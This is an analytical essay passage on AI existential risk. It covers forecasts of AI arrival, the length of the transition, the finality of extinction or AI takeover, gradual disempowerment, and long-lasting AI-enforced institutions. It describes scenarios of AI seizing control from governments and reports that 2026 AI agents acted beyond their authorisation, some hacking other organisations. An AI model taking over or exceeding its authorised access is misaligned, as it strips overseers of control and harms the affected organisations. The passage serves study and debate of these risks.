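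The AI experts of 2022 expected the annual risk of extinction to rise more than twentyfold after 2030 and then to fall by about a quarter. The superforecasters expected it to keep rising. In 2026, with rapid progress, the annual risk of catastrophe stays level until 2050 and then halves. It would still amount to about 10% per century, so if there is a peak in these forecasts, it is a low one with a very long tail. (The figures come from subtracting one median from another, which need not match any single forecaster's view.)

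Uncertainty about dates accounts for some of this flatness. Suppose the AI transition will last five years and carry a total risk of 10%, or about 2% a year. If a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 35 years, any given year has about a one-in-seven chance of falling within the transition, and she will put the risk for that year at about 0.3%. Her forecast will be almost flat even though she is certain that a sharp peak is coming.

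Real forecasts of AI's arrival have the same effect. The panel's median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a date after 2065. Together, these forecasts imply a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, another 20% by 2050 and another 20% by 2065. If its arrival brought a brief transition with a 10% risk of extinction, the annual risk would be about 0.15% up to 2039, 0.18% from then to 2050 and 0.13% from then to 2065. These figures spread the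 risk over decades, so they don't show that the danger in each possible world lasts only a few years.

A flat forecast is therefore compatible with the first premise, but uncertainty about dates explains the last row of the table less well. In that scenario, AI as capable as the best humans arrives by 2030, yet the annual risk in the second half of the century is still half that of the first decades. The experts may think that truly dangerous systems would come much later than 2030, or they may doubt that surviving the first years would make the world safe.

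In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, participants assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The median among 23 experts was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which leaves about 1% for the twenty-second century. The AI argument predicts this kind of decline. The 78 superforecasters gave 1% and 3%, so they thought the twenty-second century about twice as dangerous as the period before it. When the question described AI that made the world economy grow by 15% in a year, instead of AGI, the experts' figures changed to 3% and 5%, and most of the decline disappeared. Because the survey included so few experts and their answers depended so much on wording, it gives only slight support to either side.

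### How long the transition would last

The second premise concerns how long the AI transition lasts, not how long transformative AI takes to arrive. Somebody could expect AI to arrive in 2060 and transform the world within a year, or think that it has already arrived and will take fifty years to change much.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known source of forecasts of a fast transition. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* goes from AI that matches the best human programmers to superintelligence in less than a year, because AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. Kokotajlo is far less sure of the date. In January 2026 his 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. A September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, by Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki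 of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, includes tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that take people months.

Measured trends give some support to expectations of rapid progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records the longest software tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When the 2026 panel began its spring survey, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May that this measure was doubling about every four months. At that rate it would reach a working week before the end of 2027. However, these are software tasks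 that computers can check, and METR considers its current tasks too limited to measure the strongest models reliably.

Researchers' forecasts have also moved closer. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years away; in 2024, they gave it a 50% chance by 2042, 18 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever asked, though the data are limited. The 18-year forecast fits that pattern but the 45-year forecast does not, so the pattern alone cannot explain the change.

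People who expect a slow transition distinguish between inventing a technology and using it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because they had to reorganise their buildings and working practices. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people, firms and laws can adapt, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. On this view transformation would take decades, and companies and governments would learn from many small failures on the way. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2098 as the date when AI could automate every occupation, 56 years after their date for every task. This gap is uncertain evidence for slow adoption, because AI Impacts does not know why the two answers differ so much, and the wording of the questions probably accounts for part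 of the difference.

AI researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22% thought it did, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater, and a 35% chance that it would be comparable to that of electricity.

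The second premise holds up reasonably well under both views, since even the transition Narayanan and Kapoor describe fits within a century or two. A total risk of 10% is about 10% a year if the transition lasts one year and 0.2% a year if it lasts fifty, but either way the risk for the century is about 10%, and Thorstad's formulas use risk per century. The premise would fail if the transition never settled, with each wave of AI bringing new dangers before people had dealt with the last.

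### Reasons to expect a low peak or none

The fast view depends on the idea that AI that improves AI will set off accelerating growth in intelligence. Thorstad disputes this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Chip density, for example, doubled at a steady pace for decades only because the industry came to employ many times more researchers than it had at the start. He also argues that the slowest part of a process limits its speed, so AI that wrote code instantly would still have to wait for experiments to run and factories to make chips. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

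Growth can accelerate if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it raises the amount of research needed for the next improvement. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the speed at which AI does research, but takes 1.4 times as much research as the doubling before. Each doubling then takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take about two years and four months, though some physical limit would eventually stop them. If each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, each takes twice as long as the last and progress slows. Thorstad's evidence on ideas suggests that the required research rises steeply. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report that, for AI software, it may rise slowly enough to allow acceleration.

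AI's contributions to its own development have not yet settled whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at proposing further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If Thorstad is right, the transition will probably be slower and safer, but it could still be dangerous. An attacker can use AI to design a pathogen without any intelligence explosion, and people could lose control gradually by handing one decision after another to AI systems.

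Other doubts concern extinction itself. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by hunting them down, that humans would fight back, and that AI would also strengthen defences. Others replied that an AI might use engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or technologies that do not yet exist, and that it would need to succeed only once. The remote populations are good evidence against literal extinction, and they may help explain why the experts thought extinction a quarter as likely as a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against existential catastrophe, because a few million survivors under the permanent rule of hostile machines would have lost nearly all of their potential.

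Optimists also cite nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, the Los Angeles Times reports, as dangers that people saw and fixed in time. They add that even very advanced AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt strict rules before any AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This is plausible if AI improves gradually, and the panel does expect smaller disasters first. But panelists who expected more danger and those who expected less agreed that rapid progress would leave less time to respond to warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in minor ones. This reassurance holds only if AI systems use no more access than people give them.

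In 2026, AI agents from leading companies acted outside their authorisation several times, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents suggest that developers cannot yet reliably confine their agents, but they provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction, because causing extinction would take far greater abilities and a sustained effort against human resistance.

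The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out how far evidence could resolve the dispute. The institute asked 22 people who disagreed sharply to look for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Much of the gap came from timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

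On the sceptics' dates, the pivotal century would be far in the future. If risk after the transition will be 0.1% per century, their estimate of 0.12% is hardly a peak, and cutting it by a tenth is worth about 0.12v, compared with 20v on the concerned group's figure. If later risk will be one in ten million per century, the same cut is worth about 1,200v even on the sceptics' estimate. Someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous may therefore still have reason to care about how safe the world will be afterwards.

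## Extinction and AI takeover as final outcomes

The fourth premise of the AI argument is that the bad outcomes of the transition are final. Humanity could go extinct, AI could take control and run the world for billions of years, or people could lose control so slowly that no single event marks the loss. These outcomes differ in how final they are and how much they would destroy.

### Final outcomes and long-run variance

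A final outcome is an absorbing state, meaning one that the world never leaves after entering it. Long-run variance is the spread of long-run futures still possible at a given time. Suppose the future will be worth either 1,000 units or nothing, with equal probability. The variance is then 250,000 (a standard deviation of 500). Once either outcome becomes final, the variance is zero.

People who live before that point can affect which future arrives. If they move one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one, they gain 10 units in expectation. People who live afterwards can gain nothing this way, whichever future they are in. So the time before a permanent disaster can be very influential if people can do something to prevent it.

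Finality alone does not single out the AI transition, because people in 1900 also lived before whatever final outcome awaits humanity. The transition stands out only if it settles a large share of the variance in the future's value. Today's variance is the sum of the part that the transition will settle and the average variance that will remain after it. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out during the transition, which would make the future worth 0, and that if it survives, later generations are equally likely to make the future worth 1,000 or 200. The transition then settles about 31% of the variance. It would settle all of it only if survival also led to a fixed future, as the Value Lock-In view holds.

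In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, so these two would account for less than a sixth of today's variance. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of the other causes, including a worldwide concentration of power and space settlement. A sixth would be a huge share for one century out of perhaps ten million, but on this estimate people after this century would still decide most of what is open today.

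The bad outcomes of the transition also differ in whether they end the variance or only end human influence over it.

| Outcome | Could humans recover? | Does the variance end? | Does the perilous period end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | No | Yes, unless intelligence arises again | Yes |
| Takeover by AI with stable goals | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover by AIs that keep competing and changing | Probably not | No | No, it lengthens |
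| Gradual loss of human control | At first, and then less and less | No | No, it lengthens |

### Extinction with no successor

An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be a final outcome for humanity, but one that killed almost everyone probably would not be. MacAskill thinks civilisation would very likely recover from a collapse. Agriculture began independently in several places, and people went from farming to industry in thousands of years, while a typical mammal species lasts half a million. He also doubts that earlier generations have burned the fuel a second industrial revolution would need, since a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds more recoverable coal than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. However, the survivors' descendants would eventually have to go through their own AI transition.

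Even complete human extinction might not end intelligent life on Earth. A disease that killed only humans would spare the other apes, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. But as far as anyone knows, a species able to build a technological civilisation has appeared only once. That single case is weak evidence about the odds of a second, because humans would observe it however unlikely it was.

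Intelligent life might also exist elsewhere, although Parfit thought this fairly unlikely. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that aliens with similar values would settle the space humans would have settled, and that the future would be about as good without humans.

Let q be the probability that another intelligent species takes humanity's place, and s the value of its future as a share of the value of ours. Extinction then destroys a fraction 1 − qs of the future's value, which is 85% if q is 30% and s is one half. A species that evolved on Earth would probably have a low s, because it would face its own perilous period. Extinction would be a minor loss only if both q and s were close to 1, which would require technological civilisations with decent values to be common in the universe, and there is no evidence of any technological civilisation besides ours.

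Other intelligent life, from Earth or another planet, could replace humanity only if the catastrophe left room for it. A misaligned AI that spread through space would occupy the Earth and could reach other planets before intelligent life evolved there. If the universe contains other valuable life, an AI without moral value that expanded without limit would therefore be worse than a nuclear war that killed every human but no other species.

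### Takeover by AI

If one AI system, or a coalition of them, overpowered every government, kept the same goals permanently and could stop any rival, those goals would determine the rest of the future. Humans would have almost no chance of regaining control, because the AI could foresee and prevent a revolt. The perilous period would end, since nobody could threaten the new order, and the future could then vary only through events that even a superintelligence could not control.

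An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as humans have conserved giant pandas. The species might then be safer from extinction than ever, and a forecaster who counted only extinctions would record this future as a success.

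Treating such a takeover as final assumes that the AI will preserve its goals as it copies and modifies itself, and that it will win completely. Rethink Priorities points out that a power-seeking AI might instead end up like a powerful state, with its own interests but unable to outcompete everyone else. Humans could coexist with it for a long time and might later weaken it.

AI systems might also displace human governments and then keep competing with one another while their goals changed. Humans would probably not regain control, because they would have to defeat whichever systems were winning. The future would still be open, because one group of AIs might treat humans kindly and another might exterminate them, and humans could hardly affect which group won. Wars between AIs could also destroy everything of value, so the risk per century might stay high.

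This case complicates the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. They would be more influential than later humans, but if AIs count as people, some AIs in those later conflicts might have more influence than anyone alive today. Our efforts to shape the goals of the first generation of AIs would also matter less if later generations soon abandoned those goals.

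Other writers expect no takeover. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to join human society and pursue their goals by campaigning for legal rights. No single event would then decide the future, and humans' share of power would depend on how people and AIs competed and bargained over the following decades.

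### Gradual loss of human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They first observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people reasonably well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

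If AI can do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and governments that rely on human soldiers and officials fall behind rivals that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government with automated police could also suppress protests that human officers might have refused to break up.

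Every AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its user asked, so aligning individual systems would not prevent the outcome. Fixing one part of the problem can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to rely on the government for money just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state does. In the absolute kind, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction.

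"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the loss of human influence to AI as "effectively irreversible". Its best argument is the historical evidence that even the cruellest regimes needed people to run them, which helped to limit what they could do and how long they lasted. A state run by machines would not face that limit. In the early decades, however, people would still own most of the wealth and hold public office, and they could pass laws that reserved certain decisions for humans. The main obstacle would be competition, since a country that restricted AI would risk losing ground to countries that did not. A worldwide agreement could remove much of that obstacle, so the loss of influence is probably reversible at first and becomes harder to reverse each year.

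*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped for several decades while firms still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Some versions of the scenario may even undermine the assumption. In Kasirzadeh's version, AI erodes political and economic institutions and makes a collapse more likely. A collapse could halt the investment and chip production that further AI progress depends on.

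Gradual disempowerment fits the AI argument less well than a sudden takeover. People would lose influence over decades, so no brief period would be decisive, and many generations might have some chance to change course. Pandemics, wars and AI takeovers would remain possible throughout. Gradual disempowerment could also add to the total risk, because some AI risk estimates leave it out. Carlsmith's, for instance, covers only AI systems that seek power.

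### What an AI-run future is worth

If a takeover is final, how bad it is depends on what the AI does with the future. Suppose the aligned future is worth 1,000 units and extinction with no successor is worth nothing. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point then gains 1% of the difference in value between the aligned future and the AI-run one. If the AI-run future is worth nothing, the gain is 10 units. If it is worth 400, the gain is 0.01 × (1,000 − 400), or 6 units.

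Removing one point of extinction risk is still worth 10 units, so at 400 it is better to prevent a point of extinction risk from a pandemic than a point of takeover risk. The AI-run future could also be worse than nothing. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that suffer, because pain is a useful way to guide behaviour. If that future were worth −500, removing a point of takeover risk would gain 15 units. (These figures leave out the harm to people alive at the time, which is a reason to prevent a takeover whatever the future is worth.)

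Thorstad's formulas leave out this question because they assign no value to anything that happens after a catastrophe. Suppose that all the risk comes from takeover and that an AI-run future is worth a fraction k of the safe one. The term in his formula that depends on the safe future is then multiplied by 1 − k, so using the original formula for AI risk assumes that k is zero. If k is 0.4, the value of the earlier example, a 10% cut in a 20% risk that lasts one century, falls from about 20v to about 12v.

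Some people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, much as we are for our children. Christiano discussed this view in a 2018 essay, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Christiano replies that it is just as realistic to compare AI with the companies we create, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising its equivalent of profit.

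Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs might still have value. He imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation a little less mature than ours, then handing that civilisation control of the real world. The simulated people would not have been designed to serve human wishes, but their future might still be good. He thought that deciding which AIs would make good successors was an important and neglected problem. He still preferred to build an aligned AI first, because people could then take their time and hand over control later if that seemed right.

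This preference rests on the fact that a takeover is final, while humans who keep control can still hand it over later. Suppose that an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 1,200 or nothing, and that the aligned future is worth 1,000. A takeover now is worth 600 on average. If humans keep control, find out which kind of AI they have built, and hand over only if its future would be better, they can expect 1,100. They gain the extra 100 over the aligned future only if that future stays open to change and they investigate honestly and are willing to act on what they find. An aligned AI that permanently fixed its makers' present values would remove this option.

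Barnett rejects the argument from keeping options open because he thinks it arbitrarily privileges human values. He says that people alive today will die and be replaced in any case, either by later humans or by AIs. He also argues that a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible no matter whose it is, cannot treat an AI takeover like an asteroid impact, because a takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation rather than an empty universe.

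Barnett gives several reasons to think that an AI civilisation could be valuable. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI might process it in the same way. An AI that wanted something as pointless as paperclips could still enjoy getting them, just as people enjoy expensive watches. AIs that learn from human writing would probably absorb many human moral ideas. Humans are also poor utilitarians, since few want to create as many happy beings as possible and many would rather preserve wild nature than turn it into computers running happy minds. Barnett concludes that on this view the value of aligning AI is uncertain and may be close to zero. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, but that would be true in any century when AI threatened to kill them.

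A commenter, Ryan, replied that most of the value in a good future would come from agents who deliberately try to create it. He argued that computers designed to run very good lives could produce far more value than an economy that happened to include some happy workers, so the outcome would depend on the thoughtful and altruistic minority among whoever controlled the resources. Ryan expects such humans to agree with one another, and largely with him, after long reflection. He has less confidence in AIs, because their training may leave them with odd and very specific goals. Barnett answered that a being's happiness counts equally whether the being pursued it selfishly or someone else provided it out of kindness.

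Another commenter, Rohin, offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a random thousand of them, and his own are among the thousand. An aligned AI gives his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that holds S of the million sets has an S-in-a-million chance of including his, and gives them a weight of one in S if it does. Its expected weight for his values is therefore one in a million, whatever S is. If only that weight mattered, the AI-run future would be worth 1 unit on the scale above, and reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would be worth 9.99 units.

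Barnett disputes the model's assumption that the AI's values are a random draw. If training on human writing made the AI more likely to adopt human values, the gap would be smaller. Barnett also asked why the model would not count equally against future generations, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin accepted that human values might drift, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs because the humans share more of his background.

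Barnett's case shows that zero is a questionable default for k, but it is much weaker support for a k close to 1, since nobody yet knows whether advanced AIs would be conscious or what they would do with the universe. An intermediate k would only moderately reduce the value of preventing a takeover. An AI-run future would have to be worth at least nine-tenths as much as the aligned one to cut that value tenfold, whereas raising the post-transition risk from 0.01% to 0.1% per century is enough by itself.

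## Why risk might fall under aligned superintelligence

The third premise of the AI argument is that risk will drop to a very low level after the transition and stay there. A modest improvement would not be enough, because even at a risk of 0.1% per century humanity could expect to last only about 100,000 years. In a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman gave the best-known reasons for expecting a much larger fall. He thinks the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and he listed seven developments that would bring it down.

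### Shulman's seven developments

A rich civilisation with advanced technology could protect itself against natural disasters, for example by deflecting asteroids or feeding itself for years after a volcanic eruption had darkened the sky. This would remove very little of today's risk, since Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten thousand.

To counter engineered diseases, Shulman expects cheap detectors everywhere, along with barriers and sterilisation. The detectors would have to recognise new diseases, and they would need maintenance for as long as anyone could design a pathogen. If this succeeded, it would remove one of the two largest dangers on Ord's list after AI, but only while defenders stayed ahead of attackers who sabotaged the equipment or found something it missed.

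Nuclear war could also kill people far from the fighting, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Shulman thinks advanced technology will make neutral countries immune to this. One way would be to produce food without sunlight. This protection would not prevent the war or save the countries that fought it, and neutral countries would be safe only if nobody attacked them with other weapons.

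He also expects cheap local production to replace long supply chains as industry becomes more like software. A town with the right designs and machines could rebuild after a disaster without waiting for imported parts. That would make a permanent collapse less likely, although a small group might use the same machines to make weapons. The fifth development he expects, space settlement, would protect people from disasters confined to one planet.

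If these five developments removed all natural, nuclear and biological risk, Ord's estimate of total risk would fall by only about 3.4 percentage points, from nearly 17 percent. The one-in-ten risk from AI would remain, as would the roughly one-in-thirty risk he assigns to unforeseen human-made dangers. Detectors and food supplies work best against threats that do not adapt, whereas a hostile superintelligence could study and plan around them. Most of the reduction in risk would therefore have to come from the other two developments, which depend directly on aligned AI.

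Aligned AI might reduce extinction risk by blocking threats from misaligned AI. Part of the danger from AI may also pass without anyone having to police it. Nuclear weapons endanger people for as long as they exist, but much of the risk from AI comes from building the first very powerful systems before anyone knows how to align them, which people need to do successfully only once. However, they will want to replace those systems with better ones, and each replacement could introduce a mistake. A hundred generations of AI in a century, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a catastrophic error, would bring the risk back up to about 1% per century. To keep the risk well below that, each generation would have to check its successor far more reliably.

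Risk might also fall because advanced technology makes policies last. Shulman's example is a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction, which the same AI police enforce for billions of years. He adds that the world will probably end up in some stable state, because it will keep changing until it reaches one. But extinction and permanent tyranny are stable too, so it matters which state comes first. If each unsettled century has a 10% chance of ending in a safe order and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, humanity has a one in three chance of reaching safety. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead, humanity's chance is about 91%. A stable world may also remain dangerous, as it has under decades of nuclear deterrence.

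Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. He points out that 50% is nearly as good as certainty here, since a 50% chance of a billion-year future gives an expected 500 million years. He argues that anyone who thinks the future will be short must be more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach such a state. This is a strong reply if risk can fall to around one in ten million per century. If it can fall only to 0.1% per century, a 50% chance of reaching that level gives an expected future of only about 50,000 years.

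### How an institution could last for millions of years

The most detailed case that such stability is possible is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and C. Jess Riedel. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they don't assume superintelligence. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution with a chosen goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons or making sure people decide things democratically, AI could keep it pursuing that goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

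The founders would start by recording what they wanted. Written rules cannot cover cases their writers never imagined, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. The founders could instead store a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with them, and later generations could consult it about new cases.

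The institution would then have to protect the record from damage. Because computers store information as separate digits, a machine can compare several copies and correct any digit that differs from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a digit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong for about one digit in 80 million. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

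The institution would also need AI workers that shared its goal. Nobody has solved this alignment problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution would face an easier version of it. Its AI would need only human-level ability and would not have to outperform unaligned systems, because the institution could ban those. The institution could also use slow and expensive checks. An AI that enforced a weapons ban would have to stop every flagrant violation, but it could disagree with its makers about some borderline cases.

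Alignment might not last, because an AI must keep learning in order to do its job, and learning might change its goals. To limit such changes, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. In a difficult case, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and have them compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument reliably led the copies to change their goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. As a last resort, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

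Finally, an institution that ruled the world through AI would have to deal with rivals. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Other regimes have changed because leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers and officials switched sides. This institution would have no foreign enemies, and its AI staff would neither age nor defect. It could run far more loyal AI systems than there were humans or disloyal AIs, and use them to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

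The three writers consider the arguments about storing goals and defeating rivals solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, and admit they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, but firmly claim only a probability of at least 20%. Aliens could disrupt such a society, though probably not for billions of years. Hackers could too, since an attack on a highly centralised world might reach everything at once.

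Copying protects a goal from random damage, but it also preserves any mistake the founders made when they first recorded it. If nine copies share a flaw that makes them misjudge 1% of cases, the majority will be wrong in the same 1%. An institution can also outlast the people it governs. A pandemic could not harm an AI-run government, which has no biological parts, but it could kill everyone that government ruled. Stability would therefore lower existential risk only if the institution's goals included keeping people alive and securing a good future for them.

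There are reasons to think people would want such an institution, although being feasible does not make it likely. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that people would see many upheavals in a lifetime. Even leaders who cared only about staying safe and in power until they died might therefore need a much more stable world than today's. They could build it gradually, perhaps starting with arrangements that would last a few decades. If the chance of a breakdown were 5% in the first century and halved every century after that, the arrangements would have about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely.

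### One power or several

An institution that dominates the world in this way is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to it. A world government, a victorious state or a single AI could be one. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how such a power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build its military and police robots to obey that AI. It would periodically reload the original AI to check that newer systems had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant.

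Two or more powers could do something similar by treaty. Each would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty, and would need a way to verify that the others had done the same. MacAskill thinks such verification is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its neural network. Such a treaty would remove a common obstacle to peace, which is that neither side can trust the other to keep its promises once the balance of power shifts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to represent their compromise and give the AI enough force to uphold it.

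Stability would also be possible without a singleton if defence became so much easier than attack that every power could hold its territory forever. That would stop invasions without requiring countries to trust each other, but it would not necessarily stop a country from releasing a pathogen that spread beyond its borders or building an AI it could not control.

A settlement among several powers has more points of failure than a singleton. If any one of ten powers could cause a worldwide catastrophe by breaking the treaty, the total risk would match a singleton's only if each power were a tenth as likely to do so as the singleton is to fail. But nobody outside a singleton can correct it if its goals are bad, whereas a bad regime in a divided world would control only part of the future. A settlement would therefore be preferable if a permanent bad ruler is a greater danger than war, provided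 that rivalry between the powers' AI systems did not gradually undermine the treaty.

### What would have to go right

Five of the eighteen premises in Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities concern the fall in risk: aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, it can stop later misaligned AI, it stays aligned, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unknown danger appears. Of the other thirteen, six concern the danger before aligned AI arrives, five concern the value of the future, and two concern the moral theory that makes this value count.

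Bernard is sceptical of writing that treats superintelligence as nearly all-powerful. He thinks AI might be unable to prevent supervolcano eruptions or gamma-ray bursts, and that wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up arms races. Making AI safe may also make it too weak to remove the other risks. Biological weapons are a particular problem because either the technology must not favour attackers, which nobody can predict with confidence, or AI must stop people from using it, which may take more surveillance than they would accept.

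The premise about later misaligned AI raises the question of how big a lead aligned AI would need. An institution that controlled almost all the world's computing power and weapons would have a clear advantage over a single rogue system. Without such an institution, a misaligned AI might find a powerful country willing to protect it, or hide until it was strong enough to act. Bernard considers the claims in *AGI and Lock-in* on this point speculative.

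Bernard and *AGI and Lock-in* mean slightly different things by AI staying aligned. Bernard worries that AI's objectives will diverge from those humanity holds at the time, whereas the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* mostly keep AI faithful to its founders. An AI that perfectly preserved the goals of 2060 could therefore fail Bernard's test in 2460 if people had changed their minds by then. To pass, it would have to follow changes that people endorsed and resist changes that came from manipulation or error, so someone would first have to explain how to distinguish the two.

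The premise about bad actors matters because an AI that does what its developers want will pursue bad goals if they have them. Bernard's bad actors include terrorists, people who want a larger share of the world's wealth without increasing it, and even well-meaning leaders who have no interest in settling the stars and so give up a vast future. Taken literally, the premise is too strict, since a criminal who controlled one weak system for a week would not ruin the future. It only needs to cover control of the dominant systems. That is still demanding, because a 0.1% chance per century of a disastrous coup that captured those systems would keep the post-transition risk at 0.1% per century even if every other danger vanished.

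Unknown dangers are the hardest of the five to assess, since nobody can list them. MacAskill notes that if science eventually runs out of things to discover, a civilisation that reached that point would face no more surprises from new technology. Until then, any discovery might bring a new risk. A government could halt research earlier, but that might leave civilisation without the technology needed to survive a natural disaster or the death of the Sun.

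Bernard calculates that if all eighteen premises were necessary, independent and each 75% likely, the argument would have a 0.56% chance of being right. He cautions that readers should give this number little weight, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For instance, an AI that could remove the other existential risks would probably also be better at stopping misaligned AI.

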